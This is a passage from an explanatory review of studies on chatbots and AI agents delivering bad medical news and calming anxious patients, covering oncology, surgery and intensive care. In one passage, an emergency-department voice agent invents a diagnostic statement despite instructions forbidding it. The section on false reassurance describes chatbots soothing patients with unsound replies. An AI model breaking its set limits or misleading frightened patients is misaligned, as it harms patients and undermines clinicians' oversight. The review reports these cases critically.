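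The model also can't see how she takes the news. A doctor who stops talking can see whether the patient is crying, thinking or waiting to hear more. In a chat window, two minutes of silence could mean any of these, or that she has gone to phone her sister. Most chatbots write only after the user does, so a woman too shaken to type would get no further help.

There is also a good case for the complete reply. She can stop after the first line and read the rest on Monday, which she couldn't do if a doctor were telling her in person. She asked a direct question, and getting a series of questions in return may feel evasive. Some raters in Armstrong and colleagues' study warned that checking what patients already know can seem patronizing or like an interrogation. A short reply that gives the diagnosis and offers to explain more might suit many people better than either extreme. No published study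 appears to have compared these options.

### Patients who hear the news from a chatbot

A case similar to the invented one has already happened. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients at an oncology clinic in Antalya, Türkiye. All had been diagnosed within the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. One of them, a 42-year-old woman with early breast cancer, had uploaded her biopsy report to a chatbot because she didn't understand the medical terms. She learned from the chatbot that she had cancer, and then made an appointment with her doctor.

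Other participants used chatbots to interpret scans and blood tests while waiting for an appointment. One woman felt "a preliminary relief" but said hearing the result from her doctor felt completely different. Another stayed up until morning after reading a chatbot's answer. Her doctor then comforted her, and she no longer asks chatbots about illness. Some participants cried or lost sleep after seeing the word "cancer" on the screen or reading a list of the worst possibilities.

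A man with stomach cancer thought a doctor and a chatbot might give him the same answer, but he expected the doctor to "soften me a little and prepare me" first, whereas "the machine tells me that directly". His comment is good evidence that preparation can matter to a patient apart from the news itself.

It is harder to tell how much of the patients' distress came from the chatbots' manner. Alemdar and colleagues didn't examine what the chatbots had written, and even a gentle reply about cancer can keep someone awake. Fourteen of the 20 patients had stage I or II disease, so their doctors may have comforted them partly because the doctors had better news to give. The interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of the participants, which may have made them reluctant to criticize doctors.

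#### Simplified pathology reports

A model can make a report like the one in the invented case much easier to understand. Richter and colleagues report that when GPT-4 simplified pathology reports, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time.

This is a large improvement in depth, but it is almost no evidence about tone, because a comprehension score doesn't measure whether the wording was kind or whether the patient wanted to know. Simplifying a report may even make tone matter more. Some patients might read "invasive ductal carcinoma" and not be sure what it meant until their appointment, but almost anyone would understand "you have breast cancer". The shorter consultations may mean that doctors spent less time explaining terms, or that patients had less time to react and ask questions.

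### Direct tests are rare

The literature on ChatGPT and bad news goes back at least to May 2023, when Webb (2023), in *Proof of Concept*, described a role-play about a patient with a growth near the pancreas. Webb, an emergency physician, typed the doctor's lines, while ChatGPT-3.5 played the patient and then graded the doctor against SPIKES, so the paper did not test ChatGPT as the doctor. Webb's first message described the growth and the suspicion of cancer without asking what the patient already understood, although the patient had just asked what the tests showed. ChatGPT's feedback was generally positive, but Webb recorded only this one conversation and did not test whether ChatGPT would criticize a bad performance. In the follow-up Webb proposed, ChatGPT would again play the patient, with trainees as the doctor.

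Few researchers seem to have tried the reverse, with the model as the doctor. Assis and Guimarães Abraão (2025) reviewed research on AI and bad news from 2018 to 2024 and included only eleven studies, which covered symptom checkers and radiology reports as well as conversations. They concluded that protocols combining SPIKES with AI had received little testing in real settings.

The speeches that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote for *The Biased Oracle* come closer to delivering bad news, because the models had to announce a diagnosis. But the patients in that study never spoke, so the models couldn't ask them questions or respond to their reactions. In *How Accurate Is AI?*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten questions on behalf of an invented patient whose scan for back pain had revealed a suspicious kidney mass. Five urologists rated the answers on six criteria, and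 Gemini did best on most of them, with 4.3 out of 5 for both accuracy and completeness. None of the criteria measured empathy, and the patient already knew about the mass.

#### A voice agent in the emergency department

The closest test with real patients took place in an emergency department. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent by further training Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 500 synthetic conversations. The agent spoke with 55 older adults (average age 74) about what mattered to them. It asked five questions, including what they understood about their medical problems and what would be most important to them if time became short.

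The agent's instructions prohibited any statement about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, so it asked some of the questions that SPIKES requires and left clinicians to deliver any news. Forty-nine patients finished the conversation, which lasted four and a half minutes on average, and 52 called the agent completely respectful. When patients rated how heard and understood they felt on a five-point scale, the agent scored 4.25 and their doctors scored 4.49, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

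These ratings show that many older patients will discuss grave subjects with a machine, but not that the agent handled distress well. Thirty-five of the 55 had qualified for the study by age rather than serious illness, so the stakes were probably lower for them. Koch and Seifart, who interviewed twelve people with cancer, also argue in *Rethinking parameters of "success" in breaking bad news conversations from patient's perspective* (2024) that patient satisfaction is too simple a measure of such conversations.

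The research staff who watched the sessions noticed problems that the ratings did not capture. When several seriously ill patients became tearful, the agent answered with phrases such as "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to say "I can only imagine" instead, because "I completely understand" implies that they share the patient's experience. The agent made this mistake even though its extra training had covered replies to patients in distress.

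In another conversation it made up a diagnostic statement, despite the ban. Rahman and colleagues traced this and other early faults to the way the software stored the conversation, and saw no more of them after a repair. They argue that even a rare lapse like this can do serious harm in emergency care. A patient who hears an invented diagnosis gets false bad news with no preparation.

#### A model that can see the patient

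Some newer systems can see and hear the patient, which removes part of the difficulty. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a video version of Google's AMIE, built on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fifteen professional actors played patients in 100 primary care scenarios, with both AMIE and ten physicians. Clinician evaluators rated AMIE at least as good as the physicians at taking a history, diagnosing and planning care.

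The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their conditions, but preferred the physicians for rapport and building a partnership. The physicians had their cameras off, so their facial expressions can't explain this advantage. Nagda and colleagues say AMIE still has trouble with subtle emotional cues. The scenarios covered general primary care, and the study did not set out to test the delivery of bad news, where missing such a cue would matter more.

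AMIE could also speak too soon after giving a patient grave news. One component prepares a reply as soon as it detects a long enough silence after the patient speaks. That works for ordinary questions, but oncologists recorded by Rockwell and colleagues sometimes waited a minute or more after painful news. A system with a short silence threshold would start talking while the patient was still taking in the news. The threshold can in principle be adjusted, and Rahman and colleagues made their agent wait longer for older adults, but the right length depends on what the patient has just heard.

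### How frankly do models state a prognosis?

After a diagnosis, many patients want to know how long they are likely to live. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis to five public chatbots in April 2026. Five health professionals rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They counted a reply as unsafe if, for example, it predicted survival with too much certainty, ignored differences between patients or caused excessive fear.

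| Chatbot | Safe replies | Median empathy (1–5) | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.6% | 4.6 | 13.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 79.2% | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Copilot | 77.4% | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 69.8% | 4.0 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 62.3% | 4.0 | 14.4 |

Four of the chatbots had the same median empathy score, but their share of unsafe replies ranged from 21% to 38%. A chatbot's average empathy score is therefore a poor guide to how well it discusses prognosis. The safest chatbot, Gemini, wrote at a college reading level, so many patients would have struggled with its answers. Only the difference in safety between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically clear.

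Of the chatbots' 64 unsafe replies, 13 were too definite about the prognosis or the chance of a cure, and 10 gave unsupported or inaccurate figures. Others were too vague, or failed to tell patients which symptoms needed urgent attention. The raters judged 38% of replies about recurrence and spread unsafe, compared with 13% of replies about survival rates, though each topic had only about a dozen questions. A chatbot can answer a general question about survival from published statistics, while the answer to a question about recurrence may depend more on the individual patient.

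The raters judged caution as well as honesty, so they could mark a frank, accurate answer unsafe because it didn't say that AI information should not replace a clinician's advice. Jiang and colleagues included no patients among the raters. They also asked each question once, with no follow-up, so their study can't show whether a chatbot would ask what stage the cancer was or whether the person wanted a number at all.

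Different models can also give different outlooks for the same illness. In *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, ChatGPT-4 and Claude rated bad long-term outcomes of schizophrenia as more likely than ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard (Gemini's predecessor) did. These models are long out of date, but the result suggests that a model can be pessimistic by default, just as it can have a default tone.

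#### Giving a range

*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, recommends giving a range, or a best case, a worst case and the most likely case, instead of a single figure. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose half of the people with a certain cancer live longer than 12 months, and the risk of dying stays the same from month to month. The share still alive after t months is then:

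share alive = 0.5^(t ÷ 12)

By this formula, about a quarter of patients die within five months and another quarter live longer than two years. "You have about a year" would be badly wrong for at least half of them. A model could easily give the range instead, but a range gives the patient more to take in, which makes it more important to ask first.

Designers using the checklist also specify who will tell the patient. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, residents insisted that patients should choose whether to learn an AI's estimate of how long they have left, and some feared that knowing early in an illness could do harm. A chatbot takes that choice away if it gives survival figures to someone who has only asked what a report means.

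### Models as patients and judges

In much of the research on AI and bad news, the model receives the news rather than delivering it. In *EmoPatient* (2026), models from four developers played palliative care patients reacting to a prognosis with shock or fear, while the researchers kept the simulated physician the same and didn't evaluate it. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (2026) examined how strongly a virtual patient's face should show emotion. In *Exploration of the Role of ChatGPT in Teaching Communication Skills*, twelve medical students broke bad news to ChatGPT-3.5, which then scored them.

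Other researchers use models only as judges. In *PALLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had models look for good and bad communication in eight scripts written by clinicians. The criteria for a good response to emotion included a ten-second pause after difficult news. The GPT models were more than 90% accurate, but the task was easier than that figure suggests, because in scripts written as good examples, a model only had to decide whether each passage showed a particular good behavior, not whether the communication was good or bad.

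The best evidence for AI in this kind of training comes from a randomized trial by Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*. They assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend half an hour with either reading material or SOPHIE, a virtual patient who doesn't know that her lung cancer is incurable. Before and after, every participant spoke with a human actor playing a patient. Scores for empathy rose by 14 percentage points in the SOPHIE group and 7 in the reading group, and scores for giving news explicitly rose by 13 and 5. This shows that a model can help people practice breaking bad news, but not that it can break the news itself, because the participants did that. SOPHIE had to show believable distress and give feedback afterwards, but didn't have to notice a real person's distress or decide what to leave unsaid.

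Even the benefit for clinicians may be smaller than those gains suggest. *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the trial, reports that the SOPHIE group's overall score rose from 52% to 67%, while the reading group's rose from 59% to 65%. The two groups finished nearly level, so part of the SOPHIE group's larger gain may come from its lower starting point. For one skill, empowering patients, the researchers compared participants who had started at similar levels, and the SOPHIE group still improved about twice as much.

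### Concerns about AI in palliative care

Some people object to a model in this role however well it performs. Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people about AI in palliative care for *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists*. A main theme was that the doctor-patient relationship matters more than how well the AI performs. Participants also thought AI lacks human intuition and feel for nuance, and they wanted human oversight and better patient education about the tools. But they expected AI to make care for serious illness more efficient and easier to extend to more people. Only ten of the 22 were patients or care partners, so the study is a better guide to the range of concerns than to how common they are.

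*Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care*, a larger survey, found that most cancer patients were receptive to AI, but nearly half worried about harm. They were most concerned about medical errors and losing human contact. Better models could reduce the errors, but a more skillful chatbot would do little for patients who want to hear bad news from a person, and it might leave them worse off if hospitals used it to replace that conversation.

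Someone who opens a biopsy report on a Friday evening may have no doctor to ask until the following week. Without a chatbot, they may spend the weekend searching the internet or waiting. Alemdar and colleagues recommend more support during this period and suggest that clinicians ask patients about chatbot use without judging them. Some participants had kept their use secret because they feared the doctor's reaction. One man who did mention it said his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him.

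## How frightened patients respond to a model

Many people are already frightened when they ask a chatbot a health question, because they are waiting for an operation or a result. A warm reply might calm them by explaining what is going to happen, or simply by sounding hopeful. We can't learn from empathy ratings whether a reply calms patients, or why, because most raters are reading about somebody else's illness. We can't learn this from DischargeSim either, because its anxious patients are simulated by a model prompted to act anxious.

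### A hopeful statement or a named fear

In PALL-AI, a study at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, people with cancer chose between a short statement written by a model and one written by a palliative care physician. All 202 participants were already patients of the palliative clinic, according to Mayo Clinic's registration, *Patient Preferences in Empathetic Communication by AI vs Human Authorship*. The model and the physician worked independently from the same instructions, according to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2025). Half of the surveys identified who wrote each statement, and the researchers predicted that patients would favor the physician more when they had this information.

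The main finding so far is that 72.4% of patients preferred a model's statements addressing fear and anxiety about cancer treatment to the alternatives. It comes from a secondary analysis that the US Center to Advance Palliative Care summarized without naming the model. If about 200 patients chose once each, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points. The researchers standardized the length of the statements, so extra words can't explain the preference.

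Separate results for the labeled and unlabeled surveys do not appear to be public, and Mayo Clinic's page for the study lists no publications. If the overall figure of 72.4% covers both groups and they were the same size, at least 45% of the patients who knew which statement came from the model must have chosen it, even if every patient in the other group did. The label could therefore have had a large effect or none, though Cavalier and colleagues found only a small one in their survey of patients.

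The secondary analysis also compared how positive or negative the language of the statements was. The model's statements were uniformly positive, while the physicians' were negative. Of the emotions the researchers looked for in the wording, "trust" and "joy" correlated most strongly with patients' preferences.

Hopeful words may comfort frightened people. But the physicians may also have been naming the fear, as their training recommends, and sentiment software tends to count a word like "scared" as negative regardless of context. To take two invented examples, the software would score "You are strong, and your caring team will bring you through this" as positive, and would probably score "It makes sense to be scared of the side effects, so tell me which ones worry you most" as negative. The second fits SPIKES better because it connects the feeling to its cause and invites the patient to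 say more.

Both explanations could be true, since patients may prefer hopeful words even when a physician has done exactly what the protocol asks. A survey also puts the physician's approach at a disadvantage, because naming a fear is meant to start a conversation, and a patient taking a survey gets the discomfort without the conversation. In *Artificial Empathy*, an undergraduate's essay for the Hastings Center, Rizvi argues that future physicians need practice in staying with a patient's grief without immediately trying to resolve it, which they can't do in a single statement.

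The correlations with trust and joy don't show what caused the preference. Each patient compared one statement from a model with one from a physician, so any difference between the two, such as smoother phrasing, would also correlate with the preference. Hopeful wording isn't always preferred, since raters of the Japanese dialogues described earlier found GPT too forward-looking. A better test would have one author write hopeful and plain versions of the same statement, with and without a sentence naming the fear. It would also measure anxiety before and after, because people can prefer a statement that doesn't reduce their fear.

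### Anxiety before cancer surgery

Researchers at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center measured anxiety in men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer who were about to have the prostate removed. In their phase II randomized trial, presented in February 2026, some patients had the usual talk with a surgeon, and others also received personalized answers from a language-model agent. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* gives the results.

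| | Usual communication | With the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 130 | 138 |
| Anxiety (median GAD-7 score) | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Physicians' workload (NASA-TLX score) | 54 | 37 |
| Average communication time | 19.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, with mild anxiety starting at 5. The typical man in the usual-care group was mildly anxious, while the typical man who had used the agent scored below that threshold. The ASCO Post gives no standardized effect size, but the spread of the scores allows a rough estimate. The middle half of each group spanned 3.5 to 4 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 2.8. The three-point gap between the groups is then about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

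This evidence differs from an empathy rating because the men had cancer and were reporting anxiety about their own operation, whereas a reader rating a reply's empathy may have nothing to fear. The surgeons didn't know which patients had received the model's answers, so they couldn't have deliberately treated those men differently.

But the trial can't show that the model's tone made the difference. According to Fudan University's registration, *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, the men in the AI group talked with the model and then had the usual consultation, so they received more communication than the others. The researchers collected 3,507 questions, or 13.08 per patient, an average that matches the number of patients only if both groups are counted. So men in both groups had apparently said what was worrying them, but only one group got written answers. A nurse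 who answered the same questions in writing might have helped as much.

Other features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. The patients knew whether they had used the agent, and may have reported less anxiety because they expected it to help. The researchers randomized by room, and roommates can calm or upset one another, so the effective sample is smaller than 268 men. The standard GAD-7 measures how often a person has felt anxious over the past two weeks, so it is poorly suited to detecting a change after one exchange.

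An exploratory analysis suggested that the agent could reduce anxiety even without the surgeon's consultation, though The ASCO Post gives no figures for this. According to the version of the registration on BiotechHunter, researchers would still verify every answer before a patient saw it. The finding therefore supports a model with human review, which patients don't get from a public chatbot.

That checking also matters for the physicians' workload. Their scores on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was from 0 to 100, fell substantially, from 54 to 37, and consultations were 8.6 minutes shorter. But with about 13 answers per patient, a reviewer who spent more than 40 seconds on each would use up all the time saved. The researchers plan to reduce this burden by sending unsuitable questions straight to physicians.

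### Did information or warmth do the work?

A smaller trial separates empathy from relief more clearly. *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 people awaiting surgery for urinary stones in a Chinese hospital. Twelve hours before surgery, everyone had the same consultation with a urologist. One group then spent half an hour asking GPT-4o questions, another used Baidu's Ernie Bot 3.5, and a third had another half-hour with a urologist in person. The table gives median scores, and the cut-off on the anxiety scale is 9.5.

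| | GPT-4o | Ernie Bot | Urologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (out of 10) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Detail (out of 10) | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Questions asked | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Anxiety before the session | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Anxiety just after it | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Anxiety 3 hours before surgery | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Anxiety 3 hours after surgery | 8 | 12 | 6 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the urologists for empathy, and its patients asked twice as many questions, yet the urologists' patients were calmer at every later point. Higher empathy ratings therefore did not predict greater relief in this comparison. Seeing and hearing a urologist in person, or knowing that the urologist belongs to the team that will operate, could reassure a patient more than well-chosen words on a screen. The GPT-4o group still benefited, as its patients were less anxious three hours before surgery than at the start.

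GPT-4o had better results than Ernie Bot, but its replies were both more empathetic and more detailed, so either quality could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues call Ernie Bot's replies safe and accurate but conservative. The patients who used Ernie Bot were calmer straight after the session, but by three hours before surgery their anxiety had returned to about where it began. That rebound is a reason to be wary of studies that measure anxiety only once, right after a chat. *Evaluating the effectiveness of an artificial intelligence–based chatbot for reducing dental anxiety* (2026) reports that dental patients felt less anxious after a chatbot told them about their procedure, but the study had no control group and no evidence that the effect lasted.

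In another trial, GPT-4 probably received few signs that the patients were afraid. *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang et al., 2025) randomized 60 people who were about to have a knee replaced, 55 of whom completed the study. In the ChatGPT group, the physician shortened each spoken question to 20 words or fewer, and an assistant typed it into a new GPT-4 chat. The physician then checked the answer and explained it to the patient. Shortening the questions must have removed most of the emotional cues, and the new chats meant that GPT-4 had no access to the patient's earlier questions.

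Anxiety still fell further in the ChatGPT group. On a hospital anxiety scale from 0 to 21, both groups began at about 13.5. After the consent discussion, the ChatGPT group averaged 10.5 and the control group 12.8, a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Across both groups, patients most often asked how long an artificial joint lasts, how soon they would walk, and what to avoid afterward. A sympathetic reply without facts would not have answered these questions. However, the physician may have added the warmth, and the patients knew which group they were in.

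The most direct comparison of information with support is *Patient-Centred Communication About AI-Related Information in Perioperative Care* (2026), though it did not test a model's replies. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen gave some adults awaiting surgery a structured explanation of AI-related information and others a supportive conversation of the same length. Those who received the explanation were less anxious just before surgery and felt more in control. Attention alone can't explain the difference, because both groups got the same amount. But nobody was blinded, and Gökmen and Demir Gökmen expect that their figures exaggerate the effect.

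These trials suggest that information is more likely to be what calms patients before an operation, when the facts are usually reassuring. Most people with a kidney stone or a worn-out knee have good reason to expect to recover. The patients in PALL-AI were in palliative care for cancer, and for some of them an accurate account of what lay ahead might have been the most frightening thing a model could tell them. Hopeful wording may matter more to these patients, but it is also more likely to mislead them.

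### Four weeks of diaries

The trials measured anxiety around a single event. *More than Decision Support* followed 25 patients in China who kept diaries for four weeks while using models such as Doubao, DeepSeek and ChatGPT for real conditions, from migraine to breast cancer. More than half of the 587 entries mentioned emotional support, and every patient reported some.

Much of the comfort patients described came from explanations. A woman who was anxious about dizziness felt reassured when a model suggested low blood pressure and explained why it happens, how to relieve it and when to see a doctor. Another, flustered on the day of an operation under general anesthesia, asked a model about the preparations, risks and recovery. She felt much more at ease afterward, even though the model had told her about the risks. She wrote that her friends could offer kind words, but the model also gave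 her "very specific advice".

The model's tone also mattered to patients, mostly because it contrasted with that of doctors. One participant, whose heart "skips a beat" when a doctor frowns, found the model gentler. A young woman who feared that doctors would judge her for needing a gynecological examination felt encouraged after talking to Doubao and went for the examination.

Others felt worse. A woman with a perforated eardrum compared the model to a man who dates several people at once and "just repeats the same lines to everyone". Her complaint fits the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. A participant with stomach trouble, already impatient because she felt unwell, got a rambling answer and felt worse afterward. Long replies may be most harmful to patients who have little energy to read them.

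The woman with the eardrum problem also recorded the clearest case of alarm. On the first day, a model told her that an ear infection could affect the cranial nerves and that too much coffee would make it worse. "It made my condition sound so serious," she wrote. In her third entry, however, she described the same warning as useful because it had sent her straight to the hospital to have the ear examined. She made 13 clinical visits during the study, and her account doesn't support calling the warning needless.

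The diaries are better evidence of how models comfort or upset people than of how often they do. The participants were 25 years old on average, nearly all had degrees, and all had used models for health questions before. Researchers paid them for each diary entry, except on days when they consulted nobody, which gave participants a small incentive to keep asking. Of the 42 people who began, 7 dropped out, and the researchers excluded 10 whose entries were too brief or off topic. Those 17 may well have included the people who found models least helpful.

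### False reassurance and needless alarm

A model can fail a frightened patient in two opposite ways. One is false reassurance, which makes a dangerous situation seem safe. Suppose a man with an undiagnosed blood clot writes, five days after a knee replacement, that his calf is swollen and sore and that he is terrified something has gone wrong. The model tells him that swelling is very common, that he is doing wonderfully and that he should rest with his leg up. He feels better and goes to bed without getting the clot treated.

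Needless alarm makes a safe situation seem dangerous. A woman goes home after kidney-stone surgery, notices that her urine is slightly pink and asks a model whether this is normal, which it usually is. The model replies that blood in the urine can be a sign of internal bleeding or bladder cancer and tells her to seek emergency care. She spends the night in a waiting room and may be more afraid the next time she notices something harmless.

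False reassurance usually comes from a reply's tone, and needless alarm from its depth. The model may soothe the patient instead of asking a question it should have asked, such as whether the man's calf is warm or he is short of breath. A complete list of causes is likely to include something terrible, even if very improbable. A reply that opens with soothing words and then lists every cause can make both errors.

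When a model changes only its tone, reducing false reassurance tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose 100 anxious people describe a symptom and 5 of them have something serious. A model that tells everyone not to worry is right 95 times but leaves 5 people in danger, while one that sends everyone to the hospital misses nobody but frightens 95 people unnecessarily. To reduce both errors, a model has to find out more about each patient, which is what the models in the HELP-Med conversations did worst.

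The first of these models would score better on an anxiety scale, because all 100 people would feel calmer after reading its replies, including the 5 who should have gone to the hospital. Lower anxiety is therefore a good result only if the reply was also sound. Physicians or researchers checked the answers in the prostate and knee trials, so false reassurance probably doesn't explain those results. We can't assume that about a chatbot that patients use alone. GPT-4's answer about back pain, described earlier, could have greatly comforted a frightened patient, for example.

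Zhang and colleagues made some attempt to record needless alarm in anxious patients. Their definition of an adverse event included misleading information that frightened a patient so much that they had to leave the trial. No adverse events occurred, although GPT-4o made three errors. But only 25 people used GPT-4o, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The definition would also miss a patient who lay awake worrying and said nothing. It doesn't cover false reassurance, which patients are unlikely to report because they don't know it has happened.

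The Fudan researchers have planned a trial that could show more, *AI-Assisted Patient Support in mHSPC*. In it, 160 men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer will use the same phone-based platform, half with an AI agent from the start and half without it for the first two weeks. The stakes are higher than in the surgical trial, and the agent will reply in real time, using curated clinical information. The main outcome is the change in GAD-7 score after two weeks, which matches the period the scale covers. The researchers will also assess the accuracy of the agent's answers, but only as an exploratory outcome. As of September 2026, they had not begun recruiting.

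## Written answers for families in intensive care

Patients in intensive care are often unconscious or too ill to speak, so staff talk to a spouse, parent or child, who may have to help decide about treatment. Few clinical conversations have higher emotional stakes. Most comparisons of chatbots and clinicians used less serious questions, and chatbots usually got the higher empathy ratings. If that advantage comes from a pleasant style that a model uses everywhere, it may disappear when the patient could die.

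### What families need

Relatives need an honest prognosis, because what they expect affects what they choose. Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, cite research linking overly optimistic relatives to more life support and a worse quality of life for dying patients. They studied 137 recorded meetings between American doctors and the relatives of patients who had spent at least ten days on a ventilator. Before and after each meeting, the doctor estimated the patient's chance of surviving for a year, and the relative guessed what the doctor's estimate was:

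misunderstanding = | doctor's estimate − relative's guess at the doctor's estimate |

After the meeting, 42.3% of relatives were still wrong by at least 20 percentage points. The doctors' median estimate was 60%, the relatives' median guess at the doctors' estimate was 70%, and the relatives' own median estimate was about 90%. A relative can understand the doctor and still hope for more, so the gap between 70% and 90% isn't necessarily a failure of communication. Clinicians can reduce the misunderstanding, however. Vick and colleagues advise answering questions about prognosis directly, in addition to the plain wording and checks of understanding that SPIKES also recommends.

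Tactful answers can make the misunderstanding worse. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease a video of an intensive care doctor answering the question "What do you think is most likely to happen?" The scripts came from real doctors who expected a simulated patient to die and believed they had conveyed the risk. In the direct version, the doctor said the patient was most likely "not going to survive this hospitalization". Compared with that version, relatives thought the doctor was 10 points more optimistic if the answer described other patients or the failing organs, and 19 points more optimistic if the doctor talked about the patient's values and the decisions ahead.

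Families still need to talk about values, because they often have to make decisions for the patient. *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* (Marshall, Davis and Fogelman, 2025) suggests structured tools for sharing these decisions and resources that teach relatives their role. The trial by Oppenheim and colleagues is a reason to discuss values after giving the prognosis, not in place of it.

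Families also need someone to acknowledge their grief. Hwang, Oczkowski and Lewis (2025), in *Guidelines on Family-Centered Care for Adult ICUs*, suggest regular structured meetings and mention the VALUE mnemonic: value what the family says, acknowledge emotions, listen, understand the patient as a person, and elicit questions. A single written answer can acknowledge an emotion and invite questions, but it leaves little opportunity for listening.

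Sympathetic writing doesn't always help the bereaved. In a French randomized trial, the doctor and nurse in charge when a patient died sent a handwritten condolence letter to some of the 242 relatives taking part. A stranger might well have rated those letters highly for empathy, but six months later, 37% of the relatives who had received one had symptoms of depression, compared with 25% of those who hadn't. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress were also more common among those who had received a letter.

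### Routine questions in Dongguan

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities*, tested answers to questions that families in intensive care commonly ask. Two clinicians at a hospital in Dongguan, China, wrote 30 questions on subjects such as treatment plans, medication, nutrition and infection control. The free Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 and a single clinician each answered all 30 in writing. Raters judged the answers without knowing which came from the model.

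Six hundred relatives of intensive care patients rated their satisfaction with the answers. Physicians and actors trained to play family members rated the other four qualities. The table gives the share of favorable ratings and an odds ratio, which is above 1 if DeepSeek's answers were more likely to get a higher rating.

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Clinician | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family satisfaction | 66.7% | 43.3% | 2.22 |
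| Clarity and empathy | 66.7% | 46.7% | 2.00 |
| Completeness | 73.3% | 50.0% | 2.01 |
| Medical accuracy | 50.0% | 46.7% | 1.05 |
| Safety | 56.7% | 53.3% | 0.97 |

DeepSeek's answers were rated higher than the clinician's for communication and about the same for accuracy and safety. But clarity and empathy were scored together, so we can't tell whether its answers were kinder or only easier to follow. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeek's answers were often longer and more structured, which may have raised its ratings.

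The comparison with one clinician is a bigger limitation. Six hundred raters are enough to measure the preference for DeepSeek's answers over this clinician's fairly precisely, but not to show how DeepSeek would compare with a different clinician, who might write more warmly or at greater length.

The satisfaction result may also be less precise than the number of relatives suggests. When Li and colleagues compared the answers question by question, the difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). The two percentages are exactly 20/30 and 13/30, which would be an odd coincidence if they came from counting 600 people, so they may describe the 30 questions instead.

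The stakes were also lower than the setting suggests. Li and colleagues left out end-of-life care, goals of care, long-term outcomes and any question that depended on a particular patient's data. Some of the remaining questions were about fasting or pain after anesthesia. The relatives read general answers that weren't about their own family member, so an answer that satisfied them might have given little comfort to someone waiting outside the unit for news.

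### End-of-life questions in Sapporo

Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) at Sapporo Medical University in Japan tested the kind of question that the Dongguan study omitted. For *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, they invented three critically ill patients. One was in septic shock and needed a machine to take over the work of the heart and lungs, one had cancer and failing lungs, and one had had a cardiac arrest. Each case included five questions from the patient or family.

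Every question received three answers in Japanese. An intensive care physician wrote one alone, GPT-5 wrote another, and a different physician wrote the third by revising a GPT-5 draft. The study told both the physicians and GPT-5 to be empathetic, so it didn't measure GPT-5's default style. The comparison was fairer than those with volunteers on Reddit, because these physicians were specialists with more than ten years' experience and knew their answers should be empathetic.

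The 45 raters were 15 physicians, 15 nurses and 15 people who didn't work in health care. None of the physicians or nurses worked in the hospital's intensive care unit. Everyone rated all 45 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced. The table gives the median scores.

| | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | Physician revising GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, health professionals | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
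| Empathy, lay raters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Medical validity, health professionals | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

In the main analysis, GPT-5 and the physicians did not differ significantly on any of these measures. That alone is weak evidence that they were equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In a second analysis, which used every individual rating, GPT-5 led in empathy by 0.12 points among health professionals (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24) and by 0.22 among lay raters (0.04 to 0.40). Even the upper limit of 0.40 is well below ChatGPT's lead of about one point over forum physicians in the study by Ruben and colleagues.

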